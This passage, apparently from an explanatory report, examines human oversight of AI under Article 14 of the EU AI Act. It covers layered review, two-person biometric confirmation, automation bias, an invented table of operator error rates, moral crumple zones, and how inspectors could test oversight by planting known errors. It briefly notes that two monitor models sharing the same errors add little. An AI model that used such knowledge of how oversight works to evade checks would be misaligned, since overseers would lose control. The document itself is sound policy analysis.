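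Some of these signals don't show up in a single case. A recruiter who sees one woman's low ranking can't tell whether the system ranks women lower in general, but someone comparing thousands of results might. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend at least three layers of oversight: people who check individual outputs, people who look for patterns over time and can have the system retrained, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. This divides the work better than expecting one operator to notice everything, but no one has tested whether the framework prevents harm.

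An analysis of a hiring system found that two people assigned to oversight might each leave the work to the other. Article 14 creates a similar risk for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, because it requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. As with two monitor models, the second check adds little if both people tend to make the same mistakes, or if the second simply agrees with the first. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate, although a false match could do serious harm in these areas.

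### Oversight that nobody can perform

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) makes the strongest objection to rules of this kind. According to Sterz and colleagues, Green examined 41 policy documents and argued that the evidence doesn't support the assumption that people can reliably supervise these systems. A rule that requires oversight may therefore make a flawed system seem acceptable without making it safer. Green wanted institutions to have evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on that oversight.

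Sterz and colleagues reply that people have caught automated errors in some studies, and that it would be premature to reject oversight before defining what makes it effective. Article 14 is also partly defensible because it adds oversight to the Act's other requirements rather than replacing them. But neither point provides the evidence Green demands. Article 14 requires providers to enable oversight, and doesn't explicitly require anyone to show beforehand that operators can find the system's errors.

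### When a reliable system is better left alone

Oversight can also add errors. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people tend to become complacent or too deferential when they supervise a reliable system. They concluded that, with some exceptions, organisations should use algorithmic tools for high-stakes decisions only if the tools are significantly better than people at the relevant part of the task. They preferred to give people and machines the parts of the work that each does best.

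In an invented example, an operator corrects half of a system's errors but wrongly overrides 1.5% of its correct decisions. The table shows the results for 10,000 decisions.

| System's error rate | Errors without the operator | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors with the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 120 | 1,120 |
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 147 | 247 |
| 0.2% | 20 | 10 | 150 | 160 |

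The operator reduces the number of errors only if

error rate × share corrected > (1 − error rate) × share of correct decisions overridden.

With these figures, the system has to be wrong more than about 2.9% of the time. But the calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If the 10 errors that the operator corrects in the last row would each have killed someone, and the 150 errors the operator adds each cause a short delay, the operator is well worth having.

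Sterz and colleagues describe a method that could put Zerilli's preferred division into practice. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system decides alone if the set has only one answer, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set. But under Article 14, operators should be able to disregard the output "in any particular situation", so a provider might still have to let them reopen cases that the system decided alone.

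### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator can similarly protect the company and its technology.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) cite the Tempe crash as an example in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, because the operator faced legal liability while, they argue, the law failed to hold Uber accountable. She had neglected her job, so she was not simply a scapegoat, but Uber had designed that job and rarely checked how its operators did it.

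According to Sterz and colleagues, people are morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, enough knowledge and self-control. An operator who lacks any of these should not be blamed for failing to reduce the risk. The AI Act helps to some extent by placing duties on the provider and deployer, whose failures a court can examine. But Chiodo and colleagues note that claims may also arise under negligence law, which Article 14 doesn't replace.

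They use the theory of computation to distinguish three ways of involving a person. They treat the person as an "oracle", something a program can consult during a calculation. A consultation counts as real only if the answer can change which results are possible, and the power to stop the program doesn't count. For software that plans a car journey, the three arrangements would be:

- **Trivial monitoring:** the software proposes one route, which the driver can only accept or reject.
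- **Endpoint action:** the software finds several routes and the driver picks one.
- **Involved interaction:** the driver and the software work out the route together, through repeated questions and answers.

The arrangements differ in practice even when they could produce the same routes. A driver can answer 20 yes-or-no questions, which can distinguish 2²⁰ (1,048,576) routes, but can't choose from a list that long.

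Chiodo and colleagues argue that trivial monitoring probably doesn't satisfy the requirement for "effective" oversight, and they favour involved interaction. This goes further than the text of Article 14. For a factory robot, a good stop button may be what the operator needs, and frequent questions could cause the same fatigue as a coding agent's permission prompts.

The paper also describes a trade-off between responsibility and explainability. Repeated exchanges between a person and the system reveal more of the steps that led to a decision, but make it harder to tell which human or machine contribution caused a harm. If the person only approves the final result, it is clear who approved it, but the system's work remains opaque. The paper calls this trade-off unavoidable, but its formal definitions don't prove that. The argument depends on how well anyone can trace the effect of each answer,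 and engineers can recover some of that information if they can rerun the system with one answer changed.

Clear responsibility can still be unfair. The person who clicked "approve" is easy to identify, so they can easily become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little control over. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could learn from British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after exposure at several employers. Nobody could establish which exposure had caused the disease, so the court divided liability according to each employer's share of the exposure. This would be difficult to apply to AI because there is no obvious equivalent of exposure for measuring each party's contribution to a decision.

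### What an inspector could test

Some of Article 14 is easy to test. An inspector could press the stop button while the system is busy, time how long it takes to stop, and check that it has reached a safe state. They could also override several results and see whether the changes take effect. For biometric identification, they could check the records to see whether two people confirmed each match and whether the second could see the first person's answer. They could also ask operators whether they need a manager's permission to reject a result. Operators who do may lack the authority that Article 26 requires.

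It is much harder to test whether an operator "properly" understands a system or remains aware of automation bias. A training certificate shows only that someone attended a course, and an operator who says they know about automation bias may still accept every result. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that compliance with oversight rules is hard to test because the criteria are hard to turn into measurements.

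Courts can treat a process as automated even when a person formally makes the final decision. Chiodo and colleagues cite a case under the EU's data protection law about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, in which the court did this because the score largely determined the result in practice.

An inspector could get similar evidence by planting known errors. If operators caught 70 of 100, their true detection rate would probably be between about 60% and 78%, provided that the planted errors resembled real ones. The inspector would also have to count how often operators rejected correct results. But Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum rate of wrongful rejections, so the inspector might still not know whether the oversight was legal.
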